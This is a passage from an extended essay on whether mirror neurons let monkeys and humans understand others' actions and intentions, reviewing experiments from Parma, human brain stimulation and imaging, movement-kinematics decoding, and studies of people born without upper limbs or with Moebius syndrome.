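The probability that the keeper has a certain goal, given what she has just done, depends on how likely she would be to do this if she had that goal, and on how likely the goal was in the first place. Csibra allows that motor simulation could supply the first of these, since a monkey might estimate it from what it would do itself. But if the keeper picks up grapes in exactly the same way whether she is going to eat them or put them in a bucket, the two goals make her movement equally likely. Suppose that she eats 80 per cent of the grapes she picks up when there is no bucket beside her, and 10 per cent when there is. Seeing her grasp a grape doesn't change either probability, so the monkey should look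 for the bucket to judge whether she is likely to eat it.

If her movements differ slightly depending on what she intends, they carry some information about her intention. Suppose eating and placing are equally likely at first, and she is twice as likely to reach quickly when she means to eat as when she means to place the object. Seeing a quick reach then raises the probability of eating from a half to two-thirds. The objection therefore holds without qualification only when the movements are the same. Whether people's movements differ enough for observers to use is a question for experiments on people.

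### Csibra's alternative

Csibra thinks direct matching puts the steps in the wrong order. In his view, the monkey's brain first interprets the action outside the motor system, using what the monkey sees and what it knows about the situation. This interpretation may include a goal. The motor system then works out how the monkey would achieve that goal and partly activates the relevant movement. He calls this action reconstruction, and compares it with what animals do when they copy the result of an action in their own way.

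Csibra illustrates the proposal with a hierarchy of actions. Eating an apple includes bringing it to the mouth, which includes grasping it, which includes choosing a grip. Direct matching starts near the bottom, with the movement, and works up to the goal. Reconstruction starts at the highest level the observer can interpret and works down. If the monkey can make out only a simple movement, its motor response will start there, so Csibra can also accept evidence that observers sometimes mirror simple movements.

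Several of the monkey results are easier to explain in this way. The mimed grasp looked much like a real one, so a system that matched movements should have responded to it. When a screen hid the end of the movement, the mimed and real grasps looked the same until the hand disappeared, yet the cells responded only when the monkey knew there was something to grasp. Csibra argues that in both cases the firing reflects an understanding of the action that the monkey already has. A defender of direct matching could reply that the cells match whole acts on objects, which a mimed grasp is not. But then the brain has to establish that the hand is acting on an object before the matching starts, and it cannot do that from the visible movement when the hand is behind a screen.

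The broadly congruent cells also fit Csibra's account better. A cell that fires both when the monkey grasps with its hand and when it sees someone grasp with his mouth is unlikely to be copying the details of the movement. The 1992 study also reported cells that fired when the monkey saw someone place an object on a table and when the monkey itself grasped an object or brought food to its mouth. Placing and grasping are different acts, but the monkey may well grasp food that someone has just put down. Csibra takes this to suggest that the cells can anticipate an action, not just repeat one.

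Csibra therefore thinks that mirroring can help the monkey predict how the action will unfold from moment to moment. If the monkey already has some idea of the goal, it doesn't need the motor response to find out what the goal is. In humans, he thinks, this prediction helps people coordinate their actions. The monkey data show that the firing depends on more than the movement, as we would expect if Csibra were right, but they don't show that mirroring has this function.

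### What the container gave away

In Fogassi's experiment, the monkey could have known what the experimenter was going to do before he moved. If a container was present, he was likely to use it, and if he was reaching for a solid object, he was not going to eat it. Csibra thinks the monkey used these cues to identify the further goal, and that its motor system then responded accordingly. The experimenters had tried to keep the two grasps as similar as possible, so on Csibra's account the monkey could not have inferred the goal from the grasp itself.

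Fogassi and colleagues separated the effect of the object from that of the container in 20 cells by adding a condition in which the experimenter grasped food and placed it in the container. Every cell kept its overall preference for eating or placing, so the kind of object cannot explain the whole difference in firing. However, eight cells that preferred eating fired more strongly when the experimenter placed food than when he placed a solid object. Perhaps food made eating seem somewhat more likely even with the container there. If so, these cells were sensitive to both cues, and their firing varied with the strength of the evidence about what he would do. But people also handle food and solid objects differently, so his grip may have contributed.

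Jeannerod suggested another explanation to Csibra. The monkeys had reached faster to eat than to place, and the experimenter may have done so too. Fogassi and colleagues did not report measurements of the experimenter's movements, so the monkeys' cells might have been responding to small differences in how he reached. The test with the container near the mouth does not rule this out, because it concerned the monkeys' own actions.

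Csibra uses this possibility to pose a dilemma for defenders of direct matching. If the cells responded to differences in the experimenter's reach, they may have matched his movement closely, but the experiment doesn't show that the monkey understood his intention. If they responded to the container and the food, they did reflect his intention, but there is no evidence that the monkey discovered it by matching his movement. The argument is persuasive against the claim that this experiment confirms direct matching, but its first half is a little too strong, since a monkey that could reliably tell from the speed of a reach that the experimenter was about to eat would have learned something about his intention.

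Fogassi and colleagues could use the chain model to reply. The sight of a container might prepare the placing chain, so that the sight of a grasp then activates that chain's cells and not those of the eating chain. The context would select among the monkey's own ways of acting, and the goal would not have to be identified elsewhere first. Csibra's evidence does not exclude this, because cues available to the monkey could act directly on the parietal cells. But accepting this explanation means giving up the idea that the movement alone reveals the intention, since identifying the intention would depend heavily on the container.

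### Whether firing is understanding

All these explanations assume that the monkey understands something. Steinhorst and Funke (2014), in *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding*, object that researchers measured the neurons' firing but not the monkey's understanding, and then treated the firing as a sign that the monkey had understood. If firing counts as evidence of understanding only because mirror neurons are assumed to produce understanding, no recording could count against the theory.

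Allen makes the same complaint about circularity and gives an example. Antelopes that have noticed a predator sometimes stot, leaping high into the air as they run away. A lioness presumably has neurons that respond to the sight of this, so their activity correlates with a mental state of the antelope, its awareness of her. But she may have learned only to give up when an antelope leaps, and she would do just as well without any idea of what it has seen. To find out whether she has such an idea, we would need to look for behaviour that a simple leap detector would not explain.

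Allen admits that the comparison is imperfect, because there is no reason to think that the lioness relates the leap to her own movements. In the monkey, the same cells are active when it acts and when it watches, and it would be surprising if this were a coincidence. Allen still insists that it could be. He adds that monkeys usually see their own hands when they reach, so the link might arise from association. He also rejects Gallese and Goldman's appeal to macaques that keep quiet about food they have found. Gallese and Goldman took this to be deception, which they thought required an animal to represent what others think. Allen replies that the monkey might only be judging how likely others are to catch it with the food.

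The dispute partly depends on what understanding an action requires. Allen sets out three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that understanding an intentional action requires knowing the beliefs and desires behind it. The second is that monkeys have no such knowledge, which he describes as the consensus among primatologists. The third is that monkeys understand one another's intentional actions, which is how many neuroscientists interpret the mirror neuron results. Allen is most inclined to give up the first. Anscombe's bird gives this some support, because we can say it was after the seed without deciding what it believed about the twig. If a human observer doesn't need this information, a monkey may not either.

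Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia offered a different reply in 2010. They accepted that an observer can recognise an action without mirroring it, but called this mere visual labelling and said that real understanding comes "from the inside". Steinhorst and Funke answer that nobody has tested whether these two grades of understanding exist, and that if "from the inside" means "by way of mirror neurons", the claim is true by definition. Their criticism of the distinction as it stands seems right, although someone could give the phrase a separate meaning, for example by showing that observers who mirror an action predict its course better than those who do not.

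A more modest reply is that the firing of mirror neurons may help an animal to understand, even though it is not itself understanding. Similarly, monkeys could not see without cells in the visual cortex, but the activity of one such cell is not seeing. In a passage that Pacholik-Żuromska (2015) quotes with approval in *Can we build theories of understanding on the basis of mirror neurons?*, Elisabeth Pacherie and Jérôme Dokic argue similarly that mirror neurons can contribute some basic elements of understanding what others do in a joint action, but are not sufficient for it. Pacholik-Żuromska thinks that mirror neurons may help to explain an unreflective grasp of what bodies are doing, but that ascribing beliefs and reasons requires concepts.

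The modest reply avoids the conceptual objection, but it needs evidence that the cells affect what the monkey can do. Steinhorst and Funke say that monkeys' understanding cannot be tested in the required way because nobody can ask them about it. This is too pessimistic, since under the definition they adopt, an observer understands an action if she can recognise it and use this to organise what she does next. A monkey could show this in its behaviour. For example, researchers could let it earn a grape by going to the bucket early when the keeper was about to drop one in, and then see whether it did worse while the relevant cells were temporarily inactivated. Allen suggests testing whether monkeys are better at imitation or deception with kinds of action for which they have specific mirror neurons. The recordings from Parma did not include tests like these.

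### Whether it is a shared reaction

The firing of mirror neurons may be part of what prepares an animal to react, but it is not itself one of the reactions that Wittgenstein thought our understanding of others grew from. Like those reactions, it is quick and does not result from reflection. Wittgenstein's examples, however, were things that people do, such as tending a wound or following a string to see who is pulling it. The monkeys in Gallese's study did nothing when they watched the experimenter's hand, and even their muscles showed no activity. Another monkey in the room could not have responded to the firing, joined in with it or learned from it.

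It is also not obvious that the monkey and the experimenter share the firing. The researchers compared a cell's activity when the monkey acted and when the monkey watched, and recorded nothing from the experimenter's brain. They found a match between doing and seeing within one animal. The experimenter presumably had some similar activity when he grasped the raisin, but the results do not depend on this. The two certainly shared a bodily repertoire, since both could pick up a raisin with a hand.

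The firing of a monkey's mirror neurons cannot show whether the monkey has understood an action correctly. If someone secretly removed the object from behind the screen in Umiltà's experiment after the monkey had seen it, the neurons would presumably still fire as the hand went in, since the monkey would believe there was something to grasp. The monkey could discover its mistake only when the hand came out empty.

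Standish, in *The Vocabulary of Acts*, draws on Wittgenstein and Heidegger to criticise Rizzolatti for giving the natural body priority over the social world. He does not think this undermines the research, but argues that taking the social world into account would strengthen its basis. Even the monkey experiments partly support his criticism. Macaques do not need to be taught to eat a raisin, but Fogassi's monkeys had to learn to put food into a container and wait for their reward. When they watched the experimenter do the same, they were watching a laboratory custom they had already taken part in.

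## What human brains and human movements reveal about intention

Researchers cannot implant electrodes in healthy people's brains just for research, so most of what they know about human mirror neurons is indirect. In 2010 Roy Mukamel and colleagues recorded single cells in neurosurgical patients, and some fired both when the patients acted and when they watched actions. But these cells were not in the two areas that researchers most often discuss, the inferior frontal gyrus (roughly the human counterpart of the monkey's F5) and the inferior parietal lobule. Studies of these areas usually measure or disturb very large numbers of cells at once. When researchers call an area a "mirror region", they mean that it is active during both doing and watching, and many of its cells may not be mirror neurons. Unlike the monkeys in Parma, though, people can tell researchers what they think someone is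 doing and why.

### A cup before tea and after it

Someone who grasps a cup on a table laid for tea, with the biscuits untouched, probably means to drink. If tea is over, they are probably clearing up. In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005) used scenes like these to test whether mirror regions respond to the reason for a grasp as well as to the grasp itself. They scanned 23 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Some clips showed a hand grasping a cup against an empty background. Others showed only the tea things, either before or after tea. The rest showed the hand grasping the cup in one of these two scenes.

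Part of the right inferior frontal gyrus was more active when people saw the grasp in a scene than when they saw the grasp or the scene alone. It also responded more strongly to the grasp in the scene set before tea than in the one set after it, although the two scenes without a hand produced no reliable difference. The area responded similarly in the eleven participants told only to watch and the twelve told to work out the intention. Iacoboni and colleagues concluded that mirror neurons code the "why" of an action as well as the "what", and do so automatically. They suggested that a grasp in a familiar setting activates cells for the act that usually comes next, such as bringing the cup to the mouth.

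Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, criticise the clips for containing different numbers of objects. The hand on the empty background had only a cup to grasp, whereas the scenes also had a teapot, a jar and other things that people pick up. Seeing such things can itself excite motor areas. Iacoboni and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, and pointed out that the scenes without a hand contained the same objects but produced less activity. This does not fully answer the objection, because the activity due to the objects and the activity due to the hand could simply add up. Their better reply was that the drinking and cleaning clips both contained objects and a hand, so the sum should have been the same for both.

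However, the difference between drinking and cleaning has other possible explanations. Iacoboni and colleagues themselves suggested that the area responded more to drinking because people have more practice at it. If so, the activity might reflect how familiar an act is, whether or not the area helps people work out what the hand will do. The setting also revealed the intention, as the container did in Fogassi's experiment on monkeys, so participants may have already worked out the intention, which then caused the activity.

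### Asking what a hand is doing and why

A more direct test is to disturb a mirror region and see whether people get worse at identifying intentions. John Michael and colleagues disrupted the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, and found that people did worse at matching videos of hand and mouth actions to what they saw next. But Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in “action understanding”*, pointed out that people did no worse when they had to choose an object suited to the context than when they only had to recognise the movement. Someone who cannot identify what a hand is doing will also struggle to say why, so disturbing a region may impair intention identification only because it impairs action identification.

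Thompson and colleagues designed a task to separate the two. Participants read a short phrase, then saw a photograph of a hand and pressed a key to say whether the phrase matched. Some phrases described what the hand was doing, such as "to turn", and others described why, such as "to open". Each photograph appeared with both kinds of phrase, so the pictures could not explain any difference between the two kinds of judgement. The hands were miming, which removed the problem of extra objects. The researchers also matched the phrases for length, frequency and abstractness, because earlier work had linked abstractness to activity in mirror regions. For comparison, participants made similar judgements about household appliances, such as a fan that rotates in order to cool.

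Thirty-six people did both tasks while a magnetic coil held against the head delivered two pulses on each trial, shortly after the picture appeared. These pulses briefly disturb the cells beneath the coil. The coil was over the left inferior frontal gyrus for half of the trials and over the crown of the head, as a control, for the other half. The table combines the trials with earlier pulses and those with later pulses.

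| Judgement | Frontal stimulation | Crown stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the hand is doing | 886 ms, 76% correct | 784 ms, 80% correct |
| Why the hand is doing it | 884 ms, 78% correct | 791 ms, 81% correct |
| What the appliance does | 754 ms, 84% correct | 716 ms, 86% correct |
| What the appliance is for | 764 ms, 83% correct | 723 ms, 86% correct |

Frontal stimulation slowed judgements about hands by about 97 milliseconds and judgements about appliances by about 39 milliseconds, though the slowing for appliances was not statistically reliable. Accuracy across all the tasks fell from 83.2 to 80.1 per cent, with no reliable difference between hands and appliances. For hands, "what" judgements slowed by about 102 milliseconds and "why" judgements by about 93. If the region did additional processing to identify intentions, "why" judgements should have slowed more. If it did not contribute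 even indirectly to identifying intentions, only "what" judgements should have slowed. Thompson and colleagues therefore concluded that the region helps people identify the action, which they then use to identify the intention.

They also found that the participants who slowed down most on "what" slowed down most on "why". We would expect this if identifying an intention depends on identifying an action, or if the pulses hit their target better in some people than in others, since a person whose frontal gyrus was more disturbed would be slower at anything that used it. The correlation therefore doesn't rule out that the region contributes separately to both judgements, though it would be something of a coincidence if it contributed to them equally.

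The brain imaging provides better evidence. Thompson and colleagues scanned 37 people doing the same task. They identified 21 mirror regions, where activity rose both when participants performed hand actions and when they watched them. To locate "mentalising" regions, which are active when people think about mental states, they asked participants why and how people were doing things and gave them stories about false beliefs. Nine of the 21 mirror regions were more active when participants identified what a hand was doing than when they identified what an appliance was doing. These included parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus and the inferior parietal lobule on both sides. But none of the 21 became reliably more active when the question changed from what the hand was doing to why. Four mentalising regions did, including the left angular gyrus and the precuneus, both towards the back of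 the brain.

The scans covered both sides of the brain, but the magnetic pulses tested only the left, and Iacoboni's effect had been on the right. *Understanding Actions of Others*, a study of the brain's electrical activity, also gave the right side an important role in understanding intentions. It cites a split-brain patient whose left hemisphere was better at judging what someone was doing and whose right was better at judging why. One patient is weak evidence, but the stimulation experiment alone could not have ruled out such a role for the right side.

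On this evidence, Thompson and colleagues conclude that mirror regions contribute to identifying actions, and that people also need mentalising regions to identify intentions. This is reasonable for their task, but the task was unusual. It used still photographs, which show no speed or path from which anyone could learn an intention. The researchers deliberately removed differences in movement so that these could not distort the comparison, but this also removed a possible source of information about intentions. The hands in the photographs also held nothing, and the monkeys' mirror neurons had not responded to mimed grasps at all.

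Participants also read the phrase two seconds before they saw the hand. Someone who has just read "to open" can picture a hand turning a doorknob and check whether the photograph looks like that. She only has to confirm a suggested intention, which she can do largely from the shape of the hand. This may explain why participants took no longer to judge "why" than "what". The guest in the kitchen had no such phrase when her friend reached for the bottle.

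### How much a reach gives away

Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod objected to direct matching, arguing that the same movement can serve many intentions. Cristina Becchio, Andrea Cavallo and their colleagues have tested whether movements made with different intentions are in fact the same. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2014), in *The visible face of intention*, argued that intentions become "visible" in how people move, and that we must be able to detect the relevant features of others' movements to understand their intentions. Researchers can test this version of direct social perception with cameras.

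Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, asked 17 people to reach for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass. Nine cameras tracked markers on each person's hand 100 times a second. The researchers used these recordings to calculate 16 features of the movement, such as the speed and height of the wrist and the distance between thumb and index finger, at ten points during the reach. They stopped at the grasp, before the bottle left the table. They then looked for the combination of features that best separated the two kinds of reach, and tested it on reaches they had left out of the calculation. This combination assigned 92.3 per cent of those reaches to the correct intention. So people usually reach for a bottle slightly differently when they are going to drink from it than when they are going to pour.

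People find the difference much harder to see. The researchers showed new participants videos that ended as the fingers touched the bottle, and asked whether the person was going to drink or pour. The first group watched 100 reaches chosen because they were close to the average for their intention, and scored 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one reach of each kind, they would have picked the one that led to drinking about 61 per cent of the time. Another group watched 256 reaches, including less typical ones, and scored 0.531, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

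These figures show how much information the observers missed. At 92.3 per cent accuracy, the statistical method would classify about 236 of the 256 reaches correctly. The observers were correct 51.9 per cent of the time, which is about 133 reaches, compared with about 128 for someone tossing a coin.

Cavallo and colleagues also worked out which features of the movement observers relied on. The most important was the height of the wrist when the reach was 70 per cent complete. Observers tended to choose "pour" if the wrist was less than about 14 centimetres above the table and "drink" if it was higher. The researchers built a model of these choices and used it to select 100 new reaches that it predicted would be easy to judge. Another group of observers judged 67.7 per cent of them correctly, close to the 69.7 per cent the model had predicted. This is good evidence that observers use the movement,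 but they shouldn't be expected to do as well with everyday reaches, which aren't selected to be easy.

Even 67.7 per cent accuracy would not help much if the setting strongly suggested a different intention. Suppose that a man is equally likely to drink or pour, and that an observer watching him reach is right 67.7 per cent of the time, whichever he intends. If she judges that he will drink, the probability that he will rises from 50 to about 68 per cent, by Bayes's rule. But if he has been filling everyone's glasses, and pouring is already nine times as likely as drinking, the same judgement raises the probability of drinking only from 10 to about 19 per cent, and she should still expect him to pour.

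Other studies have been less encouraging. Naish and colleagues, whom Cavallo and colleagues cite, found that observers could not tell from a reach whether someone was going to eat an object or put it down. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* points out that researchers have usually shown observers a close-up of an arm and an object from the side. When adults saw the movements in more natural settings, they did not distinguish the intentions behind them. One difficulty is that people do the same thing in different ways. In *Doing It Your Way*, researchers found three styles of reaching for a bottle to pour from it and three of reaching for it to drink. The most common style of reaching to pour accounted for only 44 per cent of reaches to pour. An observer who had learned that people keep their wrists low when they are going to pour would misjudge anyone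 who reached differently.

Most of these experiments also told observers what the two possible intentions were. In *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023) looked for a less deliberate effect and found that seeing a reach prepared people to predict the action that followed. They describe this as rapid, implicit access to the information in the movement. The finding suggests that observers can use such information without trying to classify what they see, although Scaliti and colleagues note that earlier studies had shown that people read only some of it.

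Jacob and Jeannerod's objection fails for drinking and pouring, because the measurements show that these movements differ. But they do not show that people normally learn what others intend by watching how they move. The man with the bottle might be pouring water for his daughter or for a plant, and the researchers did not compare these two cases.

### Movement and the parietal lobe

If observers can see some of these differences, mirror regions may help them do so. Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2018), in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, scanned people as they watched the more easily distinguishable reaches from the same collection. Overall activity was no higher for one intention than for the other, so the researchers trained a program to look for differences in the pattern of activity. Using activity in the inferior parietal lobule, the program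 correctly identified 78 per cent of the time which intention a new participant had been watching, compared with 68 per cent using the inferior frontal gyrus.

However, the program did just as well with activity from around the left calcarine sulcus, an area that handles an early stage of vision. Presumably the cells there were responding to visible differences between the reaches, which doesn't require understanding why people pick up bottles. The parietal activity may reflect something more, but the program's success does not show that it does.

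In *Movement kinematics drive chain selection toward intention detection*, Soriano, Cavallo and colleagues (2018) measured when a muscle that helps open the mouth became active as people reached for a bottle. Drinking requires opening the mouth, but pouring does not. The researchers then had observers watch such reaches and used magnetic pulses to measure how readily the observers' motor systems activated the same muscle. The response varied with the goal of the reach and the details of the movement.

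Fogassi's chain model predicts this if a reach typical of drinking activates the observer's own chain for drinking. Soriano and colleagues conclude that small differences in movement select the most probable chain, which allows the observer to link the act to an intention. But the observers' brains might have recognised a drinking reach first and prepared the mouth afterwards, as Csibra would expect. Researchers would have to prevent this preparation to show that it helps people identify the intention.

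Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule*, came closer to doing this. Before the task, they gave participants a burst of magnetic pulses over either the front part of the left inferior parietal lobule or part of the left inferior frontal gyrus. Each trial showed two reaches in sequence, one to drink and one to pour, and participants had to say which was which. Participants did worse after parietal but not frontal stimulation.

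After parietal stimulation, people could still detect differences in how a hand moved when the task had nothing to do with intentions. When they judged whether someone was reaching to drink or to pour, their choices were also as sensitive to the movement as before. Patri and colleagues modelled individual trials and found that stimulation changed which features of the movement these choices depended on. It was as if someone who used to look at wrist height had started looking at another feature that varies from reach to reach but reveals little about what the reaching person will do next. The researchers conclude that this part of the brain helps to link features of a movement to intentions.

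### Whether Patri's results contradict Thompson's

Thompson and colleagues found that mirror regions contributed nothing extra to identifying intentions, while Patri and colleagues found that disrupting one such region made people worse at it. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments tested different things. Thompson's participants looked at still hands and Patri's at moving ones. Thompson's team stimulated only the frontal gyrus, and recommended further work on other regions. Patri's team also stimulated a frontal site, but it was further forward in the gyrus than the area Thompson's team targeted, so even the two frontal results are hard to compare.

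Defenders of Thompson's conclusion could also say that Patri's participants were only identifying actions. Thompson and colleagues define action identification as telling an observed action from other similar ones, and a reach to drink is similar to a reach to pour. On this view, an observer who says "drink" has classified a movement, as a birdwatcher might tell two hawks apart by how they fly. The results count against this to some extent, because participants could still see differences in movement and were instead worse at connecting the right differences with drinking or pouring. But classifying also requires connecting the right features with the right name.

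Borg (2017), in *Mirroring, mindreading and smart behaviour-reading*, distinguishes two ways of predicting what someone will do. In her example, someone in running clothes, red in the face, fills a glass from a tap. An observer might think that she is thirsty and wants a drink, and so expect her to drink. Or he might know only that people in this situation usually drink next, and expect the same without thinking about what she wants. Borg calls the second method "smart behaviour-reading", and suggests that mirror neurons could contribute to it even if they give no access to anyone's mind. Every result in the bottle experiments is compatible with smart behaviour-reading, because an observer who could only predict the next movement would give the same answers as one who grasped the intention.

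The bottle experiments still have some bearing on intention, because the man reaches for the bottle in order to drink, and drinking is his further aim. If Thompson's conclusion means that no mirror region helps anyone identify an aim of this kind, Patri's results are evidence against it. The conclusion still holds for the task with the still hands, and perhaps for reasons beyond the next movement. To settle the matter, researchers could show people the moving reaches, ask both what the hand is doing and why, and disturb the parietal lobule during each judgement.

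Another result does not fit either study neatly. *Understanding intentions from actions*, a commentary on research into mirror and mentalising regions, describes a 2013 experiment by Tidoni and colleagues in which people watched an actor who was either moving truthfully or trying to deceive them. Disrupting the left inferior frontal gyrus made people worse at telling the difference, but disrupting a mentalising region, the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, did not. Mentalising regions might have been expected to matter, because an intention to deceive seems more like a "why" than an intention to drink does. But the truthful and deceptive movements differed slightly, so observers may have noticed that something looked unnatural, as viewers of footballers' fake falls did.

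### The standing of mirror neurons

Publications on mirror neurons peaked in 2013, at 307 articles, according to *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur, who was also one of Thompson's co-authors, reviewed the field in 2022 and wrote that "the mirror-neuron 'brand' is losing its appeal." They concluded that mirror regions help people with simple aspects of an observed action, such as the type of grip, but not with inferring intentions. In another review that year, Luca Bonini and colleagues, including Gallese, wrote that the drive behind the research was "not extinguishing but evolving". Sun and colleagues rightly take the thousands of publications as a sign that the topic is still lively, but that count can include papers by researchers who think the idea is wrong.

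The reviewers disagree less than these remarks suggest. Bonini and colleagues emphasise that mirror responses occur in many more parts of the brain than researchers first thought, including the insula, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. This makes it more likely that the responses are useful in social life. It does not show that observers recognise intentions through them, and it makes that claim harder to test, because a researcher who disrupts one area may have missed another. So far, the evidence on intentions favours the sceptics. Iacoboni's result has several explanations, and Thompson's scans showed the additional activity in mentalising regions. Patri's experiment is the best evidence on the other side, though it covers only two ways of reaching for a bottle.

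Heyes and Catmur also differ from some defenders of mirror neurons in thinking that people acquire mirror responses by learning, for example when a child repeatedly sees her own hand close as she closes it. If they are right, an observer will have mirror responses mainly to movements she has both made and seen. Borg reaches a similar view of behaviour-reading, and says that "we predict what we have lived."

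*Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding* reports that observers find it easier to read an intention when the other person moves as they do. This supports the causal claim that shared reactions contribute to understanding, at least when the shared reaction is a way of moving one's hand. It does not show that sharing is necessary. In Cavallo's study, the statistical method judged the reaches most accurately even though it had no hand, but it had to be trained on reaches already labelled by whether they ended in a drink.

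## Observers who cannot make the movement themselves

Some people are born without arms, or with a hand attached close to the shoulder. They grow up watching others lift cups, play guitars and throw balls, but never make most of these movements themselves. If people recognise an action by reproducing it in their own motor systems, these observers should struggle to recognise what others do with their hands. People born with paralysed faces provide a similar test for smiles and frowns.

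People who have never been able to make a movement are better evidence than magnetic pulses on whether understanding the intention behind it requires being able to make it. Someone born without an arm has no experience of moving one to draw on, whereas a pulse disturbs the motor system of someone who has used it all her life, and its effects can spread to connected visual areas.

### Recognising a hand action without hands

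Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza have done much of this research. Their 2016 paper, *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, reported eight experiments with five people whose upper limbs were absent or severely shortened. Despite some variability, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people did. Like other people, they also saw a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, but only when the arm could reach that position without an awkward movement. Researchers had taken this effect as a sign that observers use their own motor systems.

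*Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a similar result for a man born without upper limbs, who had to say whether pictures showed a left or a right hand. Most people's speed at this task depends on how awkward the pictured position would be to adopt, and his did too. He must therefore have known something about what arms can comfortably do, even though he had never moved one.

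In their 2016 study, Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed participants "point-light" films, in which an actor appears only as dots at the main joints. Three of the five participants did relatively badly when the dots showed arm actions, but two did not, and the researchers concluded that vision alone was enough to recognise actions even from such sparse information. They later came to see this result differently. They tested three more people and, in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs.

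In one task, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants saw a third of a second of each film and then 13 progressively longer versions, guessing the action after each one. A correct answer counted only if they also named the action correctly in every longer version. Another task used 20 point-light films of arm actions and 20 of other actions, such as walking backwards. The researchers had chosen arm actions that were hard to recognise without the dots at the elbows and wrists. When they removed those dots, the proportion of these actions that other viewers recognised fell from about 88 to 8 per cent. Finally, participants watched ordinary films of an actor miming the same 20 arm actions.

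| Task | Born without upper limbs | Typical limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Mimed actions: versions of the film needed (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Point-light arm actions recognised, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Other point-light actions recognised, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions in ordinary film, out of 20 (mean) | 19.89 | 19.48 |

The point-light results for the first group exclude a woman who was also born without legs. She did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of point-light film.

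Nearly everyone recognised everything in the ordinary films, so that task could not have revealed a small disadvantage. The gradually lengthened films were a more sensitive test because they measured how much people needed to see. Both groups typically needed a little under a second. The results were about six times more likely if the people without upper limbs were at least as good as the others than if they were worse.

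The evidence of a disadvantage with the dots is weaker. The clearest sign is that, relative to people with typical limbs, the group did worse with arm actions than with other actions. When the researchers directly compared the two groups' scores on arm actions, the results were only 1.6 times as likely if there was a disadvantage as if there was none.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people usually recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of how that action looks. If this fails, they may mentally copy the movement to keep it in mind, much as someone repeats a telephone number until she can write it down. This gives them more time to identify the movement, and they may also recognise it as one they make themselves. People without upper limbs cannot do this for arm movements, and an earlier study found that they were worse at remembering hand postures, even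 for a few seconds.

Some of the eight people were better test cases than others. Four had hands or fingers, on short arms or just below the shoulder, and one woman's hands worked normally. She could presumably have simulated closing her fingers, though not swinging a golf club. People who grow up without arms may also develop unusually good visual recognition to compensate. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that such people use the same network of brain areas as other people, and that some patients who lose motor abilities as adults still recognise actions normally. One such patient, J.R., found actions increasingly hard to perform over three years as motor areas of his brain wasted away, but he recognised them as quickly and accurately as before. However, J.R. had made these movements for most of his life, so his case does not show that recognising them requires no experience of making them.

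These results rule out the view that people must simulate a movement with the same part of the body to recognise it efficiently. Simulation may still help when an action is hard to make out. In most of the 2023 study's tasks, participants judged what someone was doing, such as playing golf, rather than why. The 2016 experiments came closer to testing how people understand intentions, because participants also used details of a movement to judge what the person was likely to achieve.

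### Doing with a foot what others do with a hand

Someone without hands can still drink from a cup, perhaps by holding it between her feet. She can achieve the same goal as a person who lifts a cup by hand, but with different movements. A simulation theorist could therefore say that she understands the other person by simulating how she would reach that goal herself.

Gazzola, van der Worp and colleagues (2007), in *Aplasics Born without Hands Mirror the Goal of Hand Actions*, scanned two people born without arms or hands, along with 16 others, to find out whether mirror regions would respond to seeing a hand action in someone who had never had a hand. The regions did respond, and watching hand actions engaged areas that the two people used to achieve corresponding goals with their feet or mouths.

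This rules out the idea that a mirror response requires the observer to have the same body part. It also limits what we can conclude from the people who recognised mimed actions so well. They could not have copied the actress's arm movements, but they might have simulated a way of getting the same result. This is easier to imagine for grasping, which a person can do with her toes, than for shooting a bow and arrow, where it is less obvious what she would do with her feet.

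Gazzola's scans do not show that the response helped either person to understand anything. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think the observer first recognises that someone is drinking, and this recognition then activates her own way of drinking. This is close to Csibra's proposal about the monkeys, in which the brain interprets an action before the motor system reconstructs it. The scans fit either order, and with only two people it would be difficult to tell how typical the response was.

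Research on people performing actions makes the response less surprising. Georgetown University Medical Center described a 2020 study in which four people born without arms or hands reached for things with their toes, while others used first their hands and then their toes. The same areas were active in every case. If parts of the motor system represent reaching regardless of the limb used, seeing someone else reach could activate them in an observer who has no arms.

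Gazzola's result suggests that, for the woman watching the man at the ticket machine, being able to buy a ticket by some means might matter more than being able to press a screen with a finger.

### Recognising a smile without smiling

Krueger used reports from people with Moebius syndrome as evidence that expressing an emotion is part of having it. People with the syndrome can also help show whether an observer must be able to make a facial expression to recognise it. The usual motor theory holds that we learn what another person feels by covertly imitating their face.

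In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020), Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza tested 11 people with the syndrome and 25 highly educated young adults without it. They chose five difficult tasks, several of which supporters of motor theories had cited as cases where simulation should help. Participants named expressions shown for 150 milliseconds, and then others shown for a full second. They also judged films of expressions at different strengths, chose words such as "suspicious" or "insisting" for photographs of eyes, and distinguished real smiles from forced ones.

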